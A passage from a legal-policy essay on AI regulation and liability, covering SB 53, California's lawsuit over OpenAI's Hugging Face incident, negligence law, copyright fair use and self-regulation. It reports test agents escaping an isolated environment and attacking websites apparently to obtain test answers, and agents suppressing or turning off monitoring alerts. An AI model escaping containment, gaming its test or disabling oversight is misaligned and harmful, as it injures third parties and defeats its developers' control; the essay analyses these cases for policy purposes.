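The Trump administration wants to override many of these state laws. Congress considered blocking state AI laws for up to ten years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft a federal law to override them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development.

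An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 stays in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress acts. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, developers' duties to publish and follow a framework would come mainly from European law and their own promises. OpenAI has proposed that developers build shared standards "with or without government support" (OpenAI). The record on pausing suggests companies would be most likely to abandon such standards when following them meant falling behind rivals.

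### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of SB 53 came about a month after it took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that the framework required safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them and had therefore broken SB 53, which requires a company to follow its own framework.

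Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". The company called the wording of the framework "ambiguous" and said that it required the extra safeguards only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but the company also said it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy, so it had relied on substitute tests.

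Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release, not in the safety report that accompanied it. This seems the stronger point, because a framework does little to constrain a release if the developer can decide what it means that same day. OpenAI's best answer is that its reading makes some practical sense, since a model that cannot act alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything.

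The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Without a ruling, nobody knows how much freedom SB 53 gives a company to interpret its own promises.

### Good practice or the weakest version

Anthropic regards the new laws as a success for voluntary promises. It says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones, and that the principles behind these policies helped shape SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code. Anthropic published its framework two years before California required one, which supports this account. The laws also added what the promises lacked, such as penalties and deadlines for reporting incidents, and they bind companies that had promised little. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers, including Meta and xAI, published fuller frameworks as the compliance deadlines approached. SB 53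 is stricter than OpenAI's framework in one respect, because it covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands.

Critics think the law adopted only the easy part. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, complained of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed. Legislators had stricter options, including the first version of the RAISE Act and California's SB 1047. The latter would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

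The critics are largely right about what the American laws leave out, but those laws did not freeze the weakest version of the promises, because companies are still largely free to change what they promised. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its unconditional promise to pause, and the law did not prevent this. A company breaks SB 53 if it ignores its current framework, but not if it first weakens the framework and explains why.

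This also makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one, much as Anthropic's statement about robots.txt gave Reddit an extra claim. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because OpenAI's framework tied a specific safeguard to a specific threshold. The Future of Life Institute found that developers still rarely set numerical thresholds. Fear of liability may not be the reason, since thresholds were vague before any law existed, and Anthropic says that detailed lists of controls for future models proved too rigid. But SB 53 gives developers little reason to be more exact.

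The EU code comes closer to adopting what companies promised at Seoul, because it requires signatories to stop if the risk is unacceptable. It also requires measurable thresholds, but those in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all signed the code, are mostly descriptive. The European Commission has been able to fine developers only since August 2026, so it has had little time to decide whether to enforce this requirement.

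## Who answers for harm that no AI statute covers?

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety policies and report certain incidents, but it apparently did not require them to report the best-known AI accident since it took effect. California has sued OpenAI over that accident under laws much older than the company. If the state wins, AI developers will answer for this kind of harm much as a factory or a toy maker would. No judge has ruled yet, and the old laws fit the facts imperfectly.

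### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, in an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. Hundreds of agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to their test, and found that they had reached five customer datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

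This was a loss-of-control incident, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer fails to prevent it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said that if a foreign state had done the same thing deliberately, people would call it "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage" and probably a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that statute punishes intentional access, and nobody has suggested that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face. A court can't punish the agents either. That leaves whether OpenAI was careless and whether it misled people, and general law covers both.

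### Why SB 53 apparently required no report

SB 53 requires a report to California's Office of Emergency Services only after a "critical safety incident". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that the attack did not count, because it neither injured anyone nor caused a catastrophe, and because the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The statute lists four kinds of incident:

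- Someone gets at a model's weights without authorisation, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

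The attack would fit the third kind if it had injured somebody. Only the fourth kind needs no victim, but it excludes tests designed to bring out the deception in question. OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion does not apply. The state would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that this revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. KQED's conclusion is probably right, but no court has interpreted this part of the law.

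A report under SB 53 would have gone to the state, not the public. California requires companies to disclose many data breaches when hackers break into their systems, so a company hacked by an AI agent may have to tell the public even though the agent's developer does not. Both companies announced this attack voluntarily, Hugging Face on July 16 and OpenAI five days later. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thought the law was strong but the work was not finished.

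### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls, in a state court in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state makes its allegations on "information and belief", the usual legal phrase for things a plaintiff believes without first-hand knowledge. News coverage up to early December mentions no ruling and no formal answer from OpenAI in court.

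The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove a practice fraudulent under this law, the state has to show that the company's statements were likely to deceive the public. Unlike in an ordinary fraud case, it doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer relied on the statements. This suits a case in which the victim was another company and most users lost nothing.

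Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices, return money it obtained improperly, and surrender any profits from the practices. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total depends almost entirely on how the judge counts violations. If each of 80 lost-control incidents counted once against each defendant, the maximum would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But judges can also count misleading communications. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each violation. If a judge counted one violation for each of a million misled Californians, the maximum against the two OpenAI defendants would be $5 billion. Judges can set a lower amount, and they have to consider how serious the conduct was and what the defendant can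 afford.

According to the state, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes incidents including intrusions at the RubyGems code repository and the Wikimedia Foundation, and the taking of data from Australian government websites. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. His office served a subpoena on September 30 and says it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

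The gap between 27 and 80 looks bad, but it does not prove deception. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, or OpenAI may still have been investigating them. The state's case is stronger if OpenAI gave the public the impression that the 27 were all or most of the incidents. Outsiders cannot tell without the details, which the state says OpenAI has refused to provide.

The second claim is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as clean air or safe streets. A court can order whoever creates a nuisance to remove it or pay for its removal. California courts have applied the idea to products. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it while knowing the danger, and they later settled for $305 million. Courts in other states have been more cautious. In 2021 Oklahoma's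 highest court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product.

California has to show that the danger extends beyond Hugging Face to the public. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta argues OpenAI's tests threaten any computer connected to the internet, and that he points to power grids and hospital systems. This is the more ambitious of the two claims. OpenAI can answer that a risk of future attacks is not yet an interference with anything, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards, which would leave little for a court to abate. The state's best reply is that OpenAI has already lost control 80 times, which makes it hard to call future incidents speculative.

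Other governments are using similar laws against OpenAI's products. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, alleging that they had marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave users dangerous medical advice and helped some plan killings (EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). The Florida Department of Legal Affairs also combined claims of deceptive trade practices and public nuisance, and it wants to hold Altman personally liable. By November at least eight states were suing over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to Boone. Unlike California's case, which concerns a test inside the company, these cases concern a product on sale.

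### OpenAI's own words as evidence

Much of California's case rests on OpenAI's own statements. Bonta argues that OpenAI could foresee an AI-powered cyberattack because it had warned about them for nearly a decade. OpenAI had also assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, assurances that Bonta calls misleading. He alleges that the company did not follow its own internal policies, including its Preparedness Framework. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring that the framework called for.

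Boone notes that Bonta cites two of OpenAI's own disclosures as evidence. In early October, the company reported that agents working inside it had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models were doing. It had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the organisations its agents affected, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for disclosing further incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) also reports the company's complaint that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had found. The statement did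 not explain why OpenAI had disclosed 27 incidents and not 80.

This complaint is partly fair. According to KQED, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures by late July, but others may have had failures they did not disclose. OpenAI also had a reason to test its models without their usual safety filters, because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But that reason does not excuse weak containment. Testing without the filters calls for stronger containment, just as a laboratory needs better locks when it works with a live virus.

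The argument that every lab has the same problem is weaker as a legal defence, as the law of negligence shows.

### When a whole industry is careless

Neither of Bonta's two claims is for negligence, a claim that usually belongs to whoever suffered the harm. Hugging Face could bring one, but it would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI fell below the standard of care (how careful the law expects someone to be), and that this caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

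Defendants often argue that they did what everyone else in the trade does. The classic American ruling on this defence is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast warnings of the storm, and other tugs that heard them took shelter. These two tugs had no working radio receivers. Few tug companies supplied them at the time, although a good set was cheap.

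Judge Learned Hand, writing for the federal appeals court in New York, still held the tugs' owner liable. Industry custom is normally good evidence of reasonable care, but a whole trade may have been slow to adopt a useful device. Hand wrote that for some precautions "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". At least one company had fitted radios, and Hand thought it was right and the others too slack.

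If every major AI lab struggles to contain its agents, it may be because nobody yet knows how to do so reliably. A court would then be less likely to call a failure careless, though it could still ask why a company that knew this ran the test at all. But the labs may all have skipped precautions they could afford, in which case *The T.J. Hooper* applies directly. A plaintiff would look for the equivalent of the company with radios, such as a lab that watched its tests around the clock.

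### How much care is enough

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test for whether leaving out a precaution is negligent in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). Under his test, the omission is negligent if the burden of the precaution (*B*) is less than the probability of the accident (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). The case concerned a barge carrying flour that broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours, and if he had been aboard, the crews of nearby tugs could probably have saved it. Hand concluded that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, so it had to bear part of its own loss.

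A precaution rarely eliminates a risk, so the right comparison is between its cost and how much it reduces the expected loss. Suppose a year of tests carries a 5% chance of an escape that would cost other companies $100 million. An extra safeguard costs $2 million and cuts the chance to 1%. The expected loss falls from $5 million to $1 million, so the safeguard prevents $4 million of expected harm for $2 million. A developer that leaves it out is negligent. The table adds two variations, and all the numbers are invented.

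| Safeguard | Cost | Chance of a $100 million loss | Expected harm prevented | Negligent to omit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First safeguard | $2 million | 5% falls to 1% | $4 million | Yes |
| A second one on top | $2 million | 1% falls to 0.5% | $0.5 million | No |
| First safeguard, if the risk was lower to begin with | $2 million | 2% falls to 0.4% | $1.6 million | No |

In a real case, the two sides would argue over the last row. They may agree about the cost and the loss but disagree about whether the original risk was 5% or 2%, which decides the result. Nobody had good estimates of that risk before agents began to escape. After dozens of incidents, a developer can estimate it from the record, and the state can use that record against the developer. This is one reason to expect courts to be harder on the next escape than on the first.

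The formula also requires much more care as the possible loss grows. If an escape could do $100 billion of damage, a $2 million safeguard would be worth buying even if it lowered the chance by only one in 50,000. Few people could estimate such a small change with any confidence, so the formula is least reliable for the disasters that matter most. Judges seldom ask jurors to do this arithmetic and usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, while lawyers argue about cost and risk in ordinary language.

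Hugging Face might also be unable to recover its losses, because negligence law mainly covers injury to people and damage to property. In 2019 California's highest court refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak recover lost income because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. A company that spends heavily on investigating an intrusion may be in the same position unless it can persuade a court that the attackers damaged its systems. The attorney general's suit is therefore more important, because the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance do not require a victim to prove injury or property damage.

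### Do voluntary standards settle what care requires?

Most AI safety standards are voluntary, including the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, and developers' own frontier safety frameworks. Lawyers disagree about how much weight courts should give them. Some think a developer that follows a recognised standard has taken reasonable care, and that this should end the case. Others think the standard is only one piece of evidence, and that a jury may decide it required too little or too much.

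The first view has much in its favour. Developers would know in advance what the law expects, and engineers, rather than jurors new to AI agents, would decide technical questions. There is precedent in medicine, where most American courts largely let the profession's accepted practice define the standard of care, on the theory that laypeople cannot second-guess a surgeon. Legislators can also create a safe harbour, a rule that shields those who follow a stated standard from some liability. Ohio did this for cybersecurity in 2018, so a company that suffers a data breach there can defend itself by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as one of NIST's.

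But without a statute like Ohio's, the second view is the ordinary rule outside medicine. It follows from *The T.J. Hooper*, because if a trade could set its own standard of care by writing it down, the tug company in that case could have avoided liability by having a trade association write down the industry's practice. The comparison with medicine is also weak. Doctors have had generations to settle their practices, while AI developers have had a few years and wrote much of the material themselves. Doctors also have a duty to the patients who bear the risk, and AI developers had no comparable relationship with Hugging Face.

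NIST's framework describes how to organise risk management, but does not specify how strong a test environment must be or how often someone should check it. A developer could follow it sincerely and still lose control of its agents. Frontier frameworks are more specific, but they differ between companies, and the companies rewrite them. If OpenAI's framework defined reasonable care for OpenAI, the company could lower its own legal standard by editing the document. Courts should treat these standards as evidence of reasonable care for now, though a detailed standard written with outsiders and tested by independent inspectors would deserve more weight.

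A related question is whether a developer is negligent when it falls short of its own policy. California's highest court held in 1968 that an employer's safety rules can be evidence of what due care requires. But breaking those rules is not always negligent, since a company may choose to be more careful than the law requires. In 2002 Indiana's highest court ordered a new trial for Wal-Mart after a shopper slipped in one of its stores, because the judge had told jurors that the store's manual tended to show what Wal-Mart regarded as ordinary care. The court worried that treating manuals this way would discourage companies from setting standards higher than the law requires.

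### The incentive to promise less

The Indiana court's worry applies more strongly to OpenAI. In a negligence case, a company's promise is at most evidence of what care requires. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the promise itself can be the violation, as in Reddit's claim over Anthropic's statement about robots.txt. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to publish as little as possible, to write "we aim to" instead of "we will", and perhaps to avoid keeping a careful count of its incidents. Other developers will have noticed that OpenAI gave the attorney general's office its figure of 80 and that Bonta put it in a lawsuit and a press release within weeks.

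A developer that promises nothing can still face negligence claims, because it owes the same reasonable care as one that promises a lot. Its rivals' promises help to show which precautions were affordable. The tug company held liable for cargo lost in a 1928 storm had made no promises about radios. The largest developers cannot stay completely silent anyway, since SB 53 requires them to publish a framework. A company can also avoid a deception claim by keeping its promises, or by announcing a change before it stops keeping them. Customers and governments want assurances before they buy, so a developer that gives none may lose business.

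These replies work better against silence than against vague wording, and vague wording is also the safer choice for companies under SB 53. Judges could reduce this advantage by refusing to accept vagueness as a defence and, when setting the penalty, by counting it in a company's favour that it mostly kept a precise promise.

Under California's evidence code, plaintiffs cannot prove a company's negligence by pointing to improvements it made after an accident. Without this rule, a company might leave a danger in place for fear that fixing it would look like admitting fault. So the safeguards OpenAI added after July should not count against it in a negligence case, but plaintiffs can still use the assurances it gave before July.

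Disclosure of incidents may need a similar rule, and aviation has one. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a NASA programme that removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A version for AI developers might encourage them to report minor escapes that harmed nobody, but on the same terms it would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

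## Does what developers do before a ruling change the ruling?

Developers have usually been acting on their own answer to an open question about AI for years before a judge or legislator takes it up, and their actions can influence the official answer. Buying licences can strengthen copyright owners' claim to payment. A product with millions of users is hard to ban, and a company that copies first may win in court if it limits the harm. If developers hold back, their restraint may become the rule. Developers also lobby for the rules they want.

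### Licences that become evidence

The law professor James Gibson explained in *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (2007) how caution can shrink fair use. Film studios, for example, often pay for permission to show a poster in the background of a scene, even where a court would probably let them show it for free. A licence is cheap, while a lawsuit could bring statutory damages or an injunction that stops the film. Once enough studios pay, a market for such licences exists. The fourth fair use factor concerns harm to the market, so a judge can count an unpaid fee as harm. The next studio then has a weaker defence and more reason to pay. Through this process, which Gibson called doctrinal feedback, owners gain rights without new legislation and often without winning a lawsuit.

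In 1994, for example, the federal appeals court in New York ruled that it was not fair use for scientists at the oil company Texaco to photocopy journal articles for their files. Publishers had set up an agency, the Copyright Clearance Center, to sell permission to photocopy, and the majority counted the fees Texaco had not paid as market harm. Judge Dennis Jacobs objected in dissent that the majority was rejecting fair use by relying on a licensing market that would fully form only if courts rejected fair use.

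This is the circularity objection. No defendant who claims fair use has paid the owner for the use, so if a missing fee always counts as harm, the fourth factor always favours the owner. Courts usually answer that they count only fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". In 1997 the same court applied this test to a claim by Faith Ringgold, an artist whose quilt had appeared in a television comedy. She could show that others had asked to license her work for the screen, although she had turned down a request. The test stops an owner from inventing a market for the lawsuit, but it doesn't fully answer Gibson, because some customers in a real market may be paying only out of fear of being sued.

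The dispute came up again in Thomson Reuters' case against Ross over the Westlaw headnotes. The Third Circuit's *Transcript from the audio recording of the oral argument* (2026) records both sides' arguments at the June 2026 hearing. Ross's lawyer, Mark Davies, said it would be circular if a company could invent a use and then lose because the owner claimed it would have done the same. Thomson Reuters' lawyer, Dale Cendali, replied that Ross's own conduct proved there was a market, because Ross "paid money to someone else" for the material when Thomson Reuters refused it a licence.

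This is an example of Gibson's mechanism, since Ross's purchase became evidence against Ross. The evidence is weaker than Cendali made it sound. Ross paid for finished legal memos, which took a lot of work to write, so the price doesn't show how much the headnotes in them were worth.

Thomson Reuters (2025) had better evidence in its brief. It had trained its own software on the headnotes, and other legal research companies used AI and might want them too. It also argued that courts should consider what would happen if everybody did what Ross did, because nobody would pay to train on Westlaw if any competitor could do it for free. It defended its refusal to sell to Ross by arguing that an owner can decide when to enter a market.

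Fifteen law professors supporting Thomson Reuters listed deals to show that a market existed (Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues, 2025, *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors*). They reported that Google agreed to pay Reddit $60 million a year, and that the publisher Wiley earned $40 million from AI licences in its 2025 financial year. Some of their examples are poor. One is a grant to explore legal AI tools, not a licence, and the Reddit and Wiley deals came years after Ross had copied the headnotes. A company that copied before anyone was selling licences can apparently lose partly because others started selling them later.

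*AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) quotes the Third Circuit as finding that the market for licensing headnotes to train AI "is rapidly developing". It adds that the judges did not think the lack of outside licences disproved a market, since Thomson Reuters was already using the headnotes for its own AI. But Mills's title overstates the role of licensing markets, because Ross's direct competition with Westlaw would have counted against Ross even if nobody had ever sold a training licence.

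The two California judges who ruled on Anthropic and Meta avoided this circular reasoning by refusing to count lost training fees at all. Until appeals courts settle the disagreement, every licence a developer buys may help the owners suing its rivals. A developer can reduce this effect by paying for something other than permission to copy, such as clean files or a live feed. Reddit's deals partly do this, because its users own the copyright in their posts and Reddit mainly sells access. Asking for a licence is safer than buying one, because the Supreme Court held in 1994, in a case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", that a refused request does not count against fair use.

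Gibson's argument assumes that the cautious buyers had a good fair use defence. If training on novels hurts novelists, judges should take the licences into account as evidence that developers can afford to pay.

### Too popular to ban

In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017), the law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry described a much bolder strategy, in which changing the law is a significant part of a company's business plan. The company starts in a legal grey area, or breaks the law, and grows fast before officials respond. By then a ban would take a product or service away from many voters, and the company asks its customers to defend it.

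Uber is their best-known example. It opened in San Francisco in 2010 as UberCab, using professional drivers. That October, city and state regulators ordered it to stop operating without the right licences. Uber dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. In 2012 two rivals, Lyft and Sidecar, began letting ordinary people carry passengers in their own cars. Uber held back because of the legal risk while its rivals grew. In April 2013 its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, announced that Uber would offer the same service wherever regulators had "tacitly approved" it, which in practice meant wherever they had not acted against a competitor.

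That September, about a year after the practice began, California's regulator allowed it by creating a new legal category for these companies. They had to get a permit, run background checks on drivers and carry insurance of $1 million per incident.

Uber used its customers to put pressure on officials who resisted it. In July 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting the growth of companies like Uber. Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app, which showed New Yorkers long waits or no cars, and the city dropped the plan within days. In 2016 Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a referendum against Austin's fingerprint checks for drivers, and lost. They left the city, and a year later the Texas legislature overrode the rule.

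This success had limits. New York capped new vehicle licences in 2018, after the number of cars had grown enormously. German courts banned Uber's service with unlicensed drivers. In 2017 The New York Times revealed that Uber had used software called Greyball to identify officials who were trying to catch its drivers and show them a fake version of the app. This deception made it hard for Uber to claim that it was testing the law openly.

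Uber had a fair argument that taxi rules partly protected taxi licence owners, and that passengers could not know what they were missing until somebody offered it. But a product's popularity shows only that its customers benefit, and we can learn little from it about the harm to people who don't use the product.

This matters for AI because many of the people affected by training never chose to take part. Popularity has also helped AI developers less in court than it helped Uber with politicians. ChatGPT had a very large number of users in Germany when the Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics, and the judges still refused to give the company six months to adjust. American judges have more room to consider the public, since they can refuse an injunction that would harm the public and award money instead. A developer with millions of users may therefore have to pay damages but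 keep its model.

### Google Books

AI developers cite Google's scanning of library books more often than any other precedent for copying first. In December 2004 Google announced that it would scan the collections of several large libraries without asking the authors. After publishers protested, it paused scanning copyrighted books for a few months in 2005 so that copyright owners could list titles to leave out. The Authors Guild sued that September, and five publishers followed.

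The parties tried to settle in 2008 for $125 million. Judge Denny Chin rejected the deal in 2011 because it would also have let Google sell whole books without the copyright owners' permission. He thought Congress should decide whether to allow that. In 2013 Chin ruled that the scanning was fair use, and the appeals court in New York agreed in October 2015, nearly 11 years after the announcement. By then Google had scanned more than 20 million books.

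The judges paid close attention to how Google had limited the harm:

- A search showed at most three snippets from a book, each about an eighth of a page.
- Repeating the search brought up the same snippets, and Google permanently hid one page in every ten.
- Google showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or short poems, where a few lines might be all the reader wanted.
- Owners could ask Google to stop showing snippets from their books.
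- Google kept the scans on computers that were not connected to the public internet.

The Authors Guild's own researchers tried for weeks to piece books together from snippets, and never got more than 16% of one.

The long lawsuit helped Google because it gave the court evidence to consider. In 2005 a judge would have had to guess how a searchable library would affect book sales. By 2013 scholars were using it for research, and the authors could not show that it had replaced their books. Google, unlike Ross, could also afford a long lawsuit.

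If Chin had approved the 2008 settlement, it might have created the licensing market that Gibson warned about. The next company to scan books would have had to claim fair use when Google had already paid.

Developers now argue that training, like Google's index, copies whole books but gives the public something other than the books. Judge Alsup accepted much of this argument in Anthropic's case. He compared the software that kept Claude from repeating protected text to Google's limits on snippets. Ross made the same argument and lost. Aistars and colleagues point out that Google's snippets did not replace the books, whereas Ross built its product to replace Westlaw. Thomson Reuters also argued that Google's service could lead a reader to buy the original.

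The precedent also helps a developer less if it used pirated files, because Google scanned books that libraries had acquired lawfully. Generative models raise a further problem because, unlike Google's index, they can write competing novels. A developer that relies on Google Books should at least be able to point to limits as specific as Google's, and to test them as hard as the Authors Guild tested Google's.

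### The 1974 pause on genetic engineering

Biologists took the opposite course in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some worried that a harmless gut bacterium might pick up genes that caused cancer or antibiotic resistance and then escape from the laboratory.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments and asking the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines. No law required researchers to comply, but as far as anyone knows, they all did.

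About 140 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how work could resume. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary care, while riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They thought a few experiments were too dangerous to do. The NIH adopted this approach in its guidelines of June 1976.

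Officials adopted the scientists' rule partly because the scientists had a workable draft ready when one was needed. The NIH paid for much of the research, so it could enforce the guidelines by withdrawing grants. The guidelines did not bind private companies, though some chose to comply.

Critics think the scientists kept control by acting first. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that they had defined the problem narrowly, as one of laboratory safety that experts could solve. The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. In 1977 Congress considered several bills to regulate the research, which many biologists lobbied against, and none passed.

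The critics are right that scientists set the agenda, but the public was not shut out for long. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied them. The panel let them go ahead with extra precautions. The government later added more outsiders to the NIH's advisory committee. The NIH relaxed its rules from 1978, as evidence grew that the original fears had been exaggerated. Scientists had an interest in relaxing the rules, but decades of experience have mostly supported the decision.

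AI developers would find a similar pause harder to keep. Berg's pause lasted about seven months and involved a small community that depended on public money and faced little commercial competition. Frontier developers raise private money and compete with each other. American legislators adopted the developers' safety frameworks but left out the promise to pause.

### Asking for an exemption

Besides setting an example, many developers have asked governments to settle the copyright question in their favour. OpenAI told a committee of Britain's House of Lords that it would be "impossible" to train leading models without copyrighted material. In March 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for its AI plan, OpenAI urged it to protect the freedom of American models to learn from such material, and warned that China would otherwise win the AI race. Google also asked for flexible copyright rules.

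In December 2024 the British government proposed to let developers train on any work whose owner had not opted out. Musicians and authors campaigned against the proposal, and ministers backed away from it. Here the regulatory entrepreneurs' advantage went to their opponents, because the people who stood to lose were famous and well organised.

Asking for an exemption can weaken a developer's position in court, because an opponent can argue that nobody would lobby for a right they already had. The developer can reply that a company may reasonably want certainty, just as the film studios Gibson describes buy licences they probably don't need.

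Some of the same arguments appear in lawsuits. In March 2026 Ross told the Third Circuit that fair use for AI training was "paramount" to national security. Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reports that Ross cited filings in Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department as proof that the government relies on AI models. Thomson Reuters had already answered in its brief that a legal search engine "has nothing to do with national security". Ross still lost. A legislature could give the argument more weight, since legislators can consider national interests that a judge deciding between two companies mostly cannot.

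### Self-regulation as a shield

Critics suspect that AI developers adopt voluntary rules to avoid binding ones. A company facing a new law can point to its safety tools, published policies and promises, and say that the problem is already under control. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had sent a paper to EU officials the year before, while they were drafting the AI Act. In it, OpenAI described its safety measures and argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now complained that OpenAI boasted about these measures but objected when politicians wanted to make them the legal minimum.

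There is good evidence from other industries that what companies do before the law is settled can change the outcome. In 1994, under threat of legislation from the US Senate, video game companies created their own age ratings, and Congress passed no law. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found in 2000 that American companies cut toxic emissions more where the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, was greater.

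Voluntary rules without penalties can be weak. After a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the chemical industry set up a safety programme called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its American members had improved their environmental record more slowly than companies outside it.

But self-regulation can still leave everybody better off, as Maxwell and colleagues showed, because companies reduce the harm and citizens avoid the expense of a political fight. This depends on the threat of a law staying credible. If companies can remove the threat and then drop their promises, the public loses both the law and the promises. That is a worry for AI, since several developers weakened their promises to pause while Congress was considering whether to block state regulation.

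The record on frontier safety doesn't fit the strongest version of the charge. The frameworks did not stop California from passing SB 53, and they made it easier to write. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, which a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would have had little reason to do. However, a company gives up little by supporting a law that requires its rivals to do what it already does.

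In August 2025, OpenAI instead asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have spared developers duplicate paperwork, which is a reasonable aim. But it would also have let them satisfy a legal duty to one government by signing a voluntary agreement with another, and companies can usually leave voluntary agreements.

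## How should a developer choose when a frontier practice has no law?

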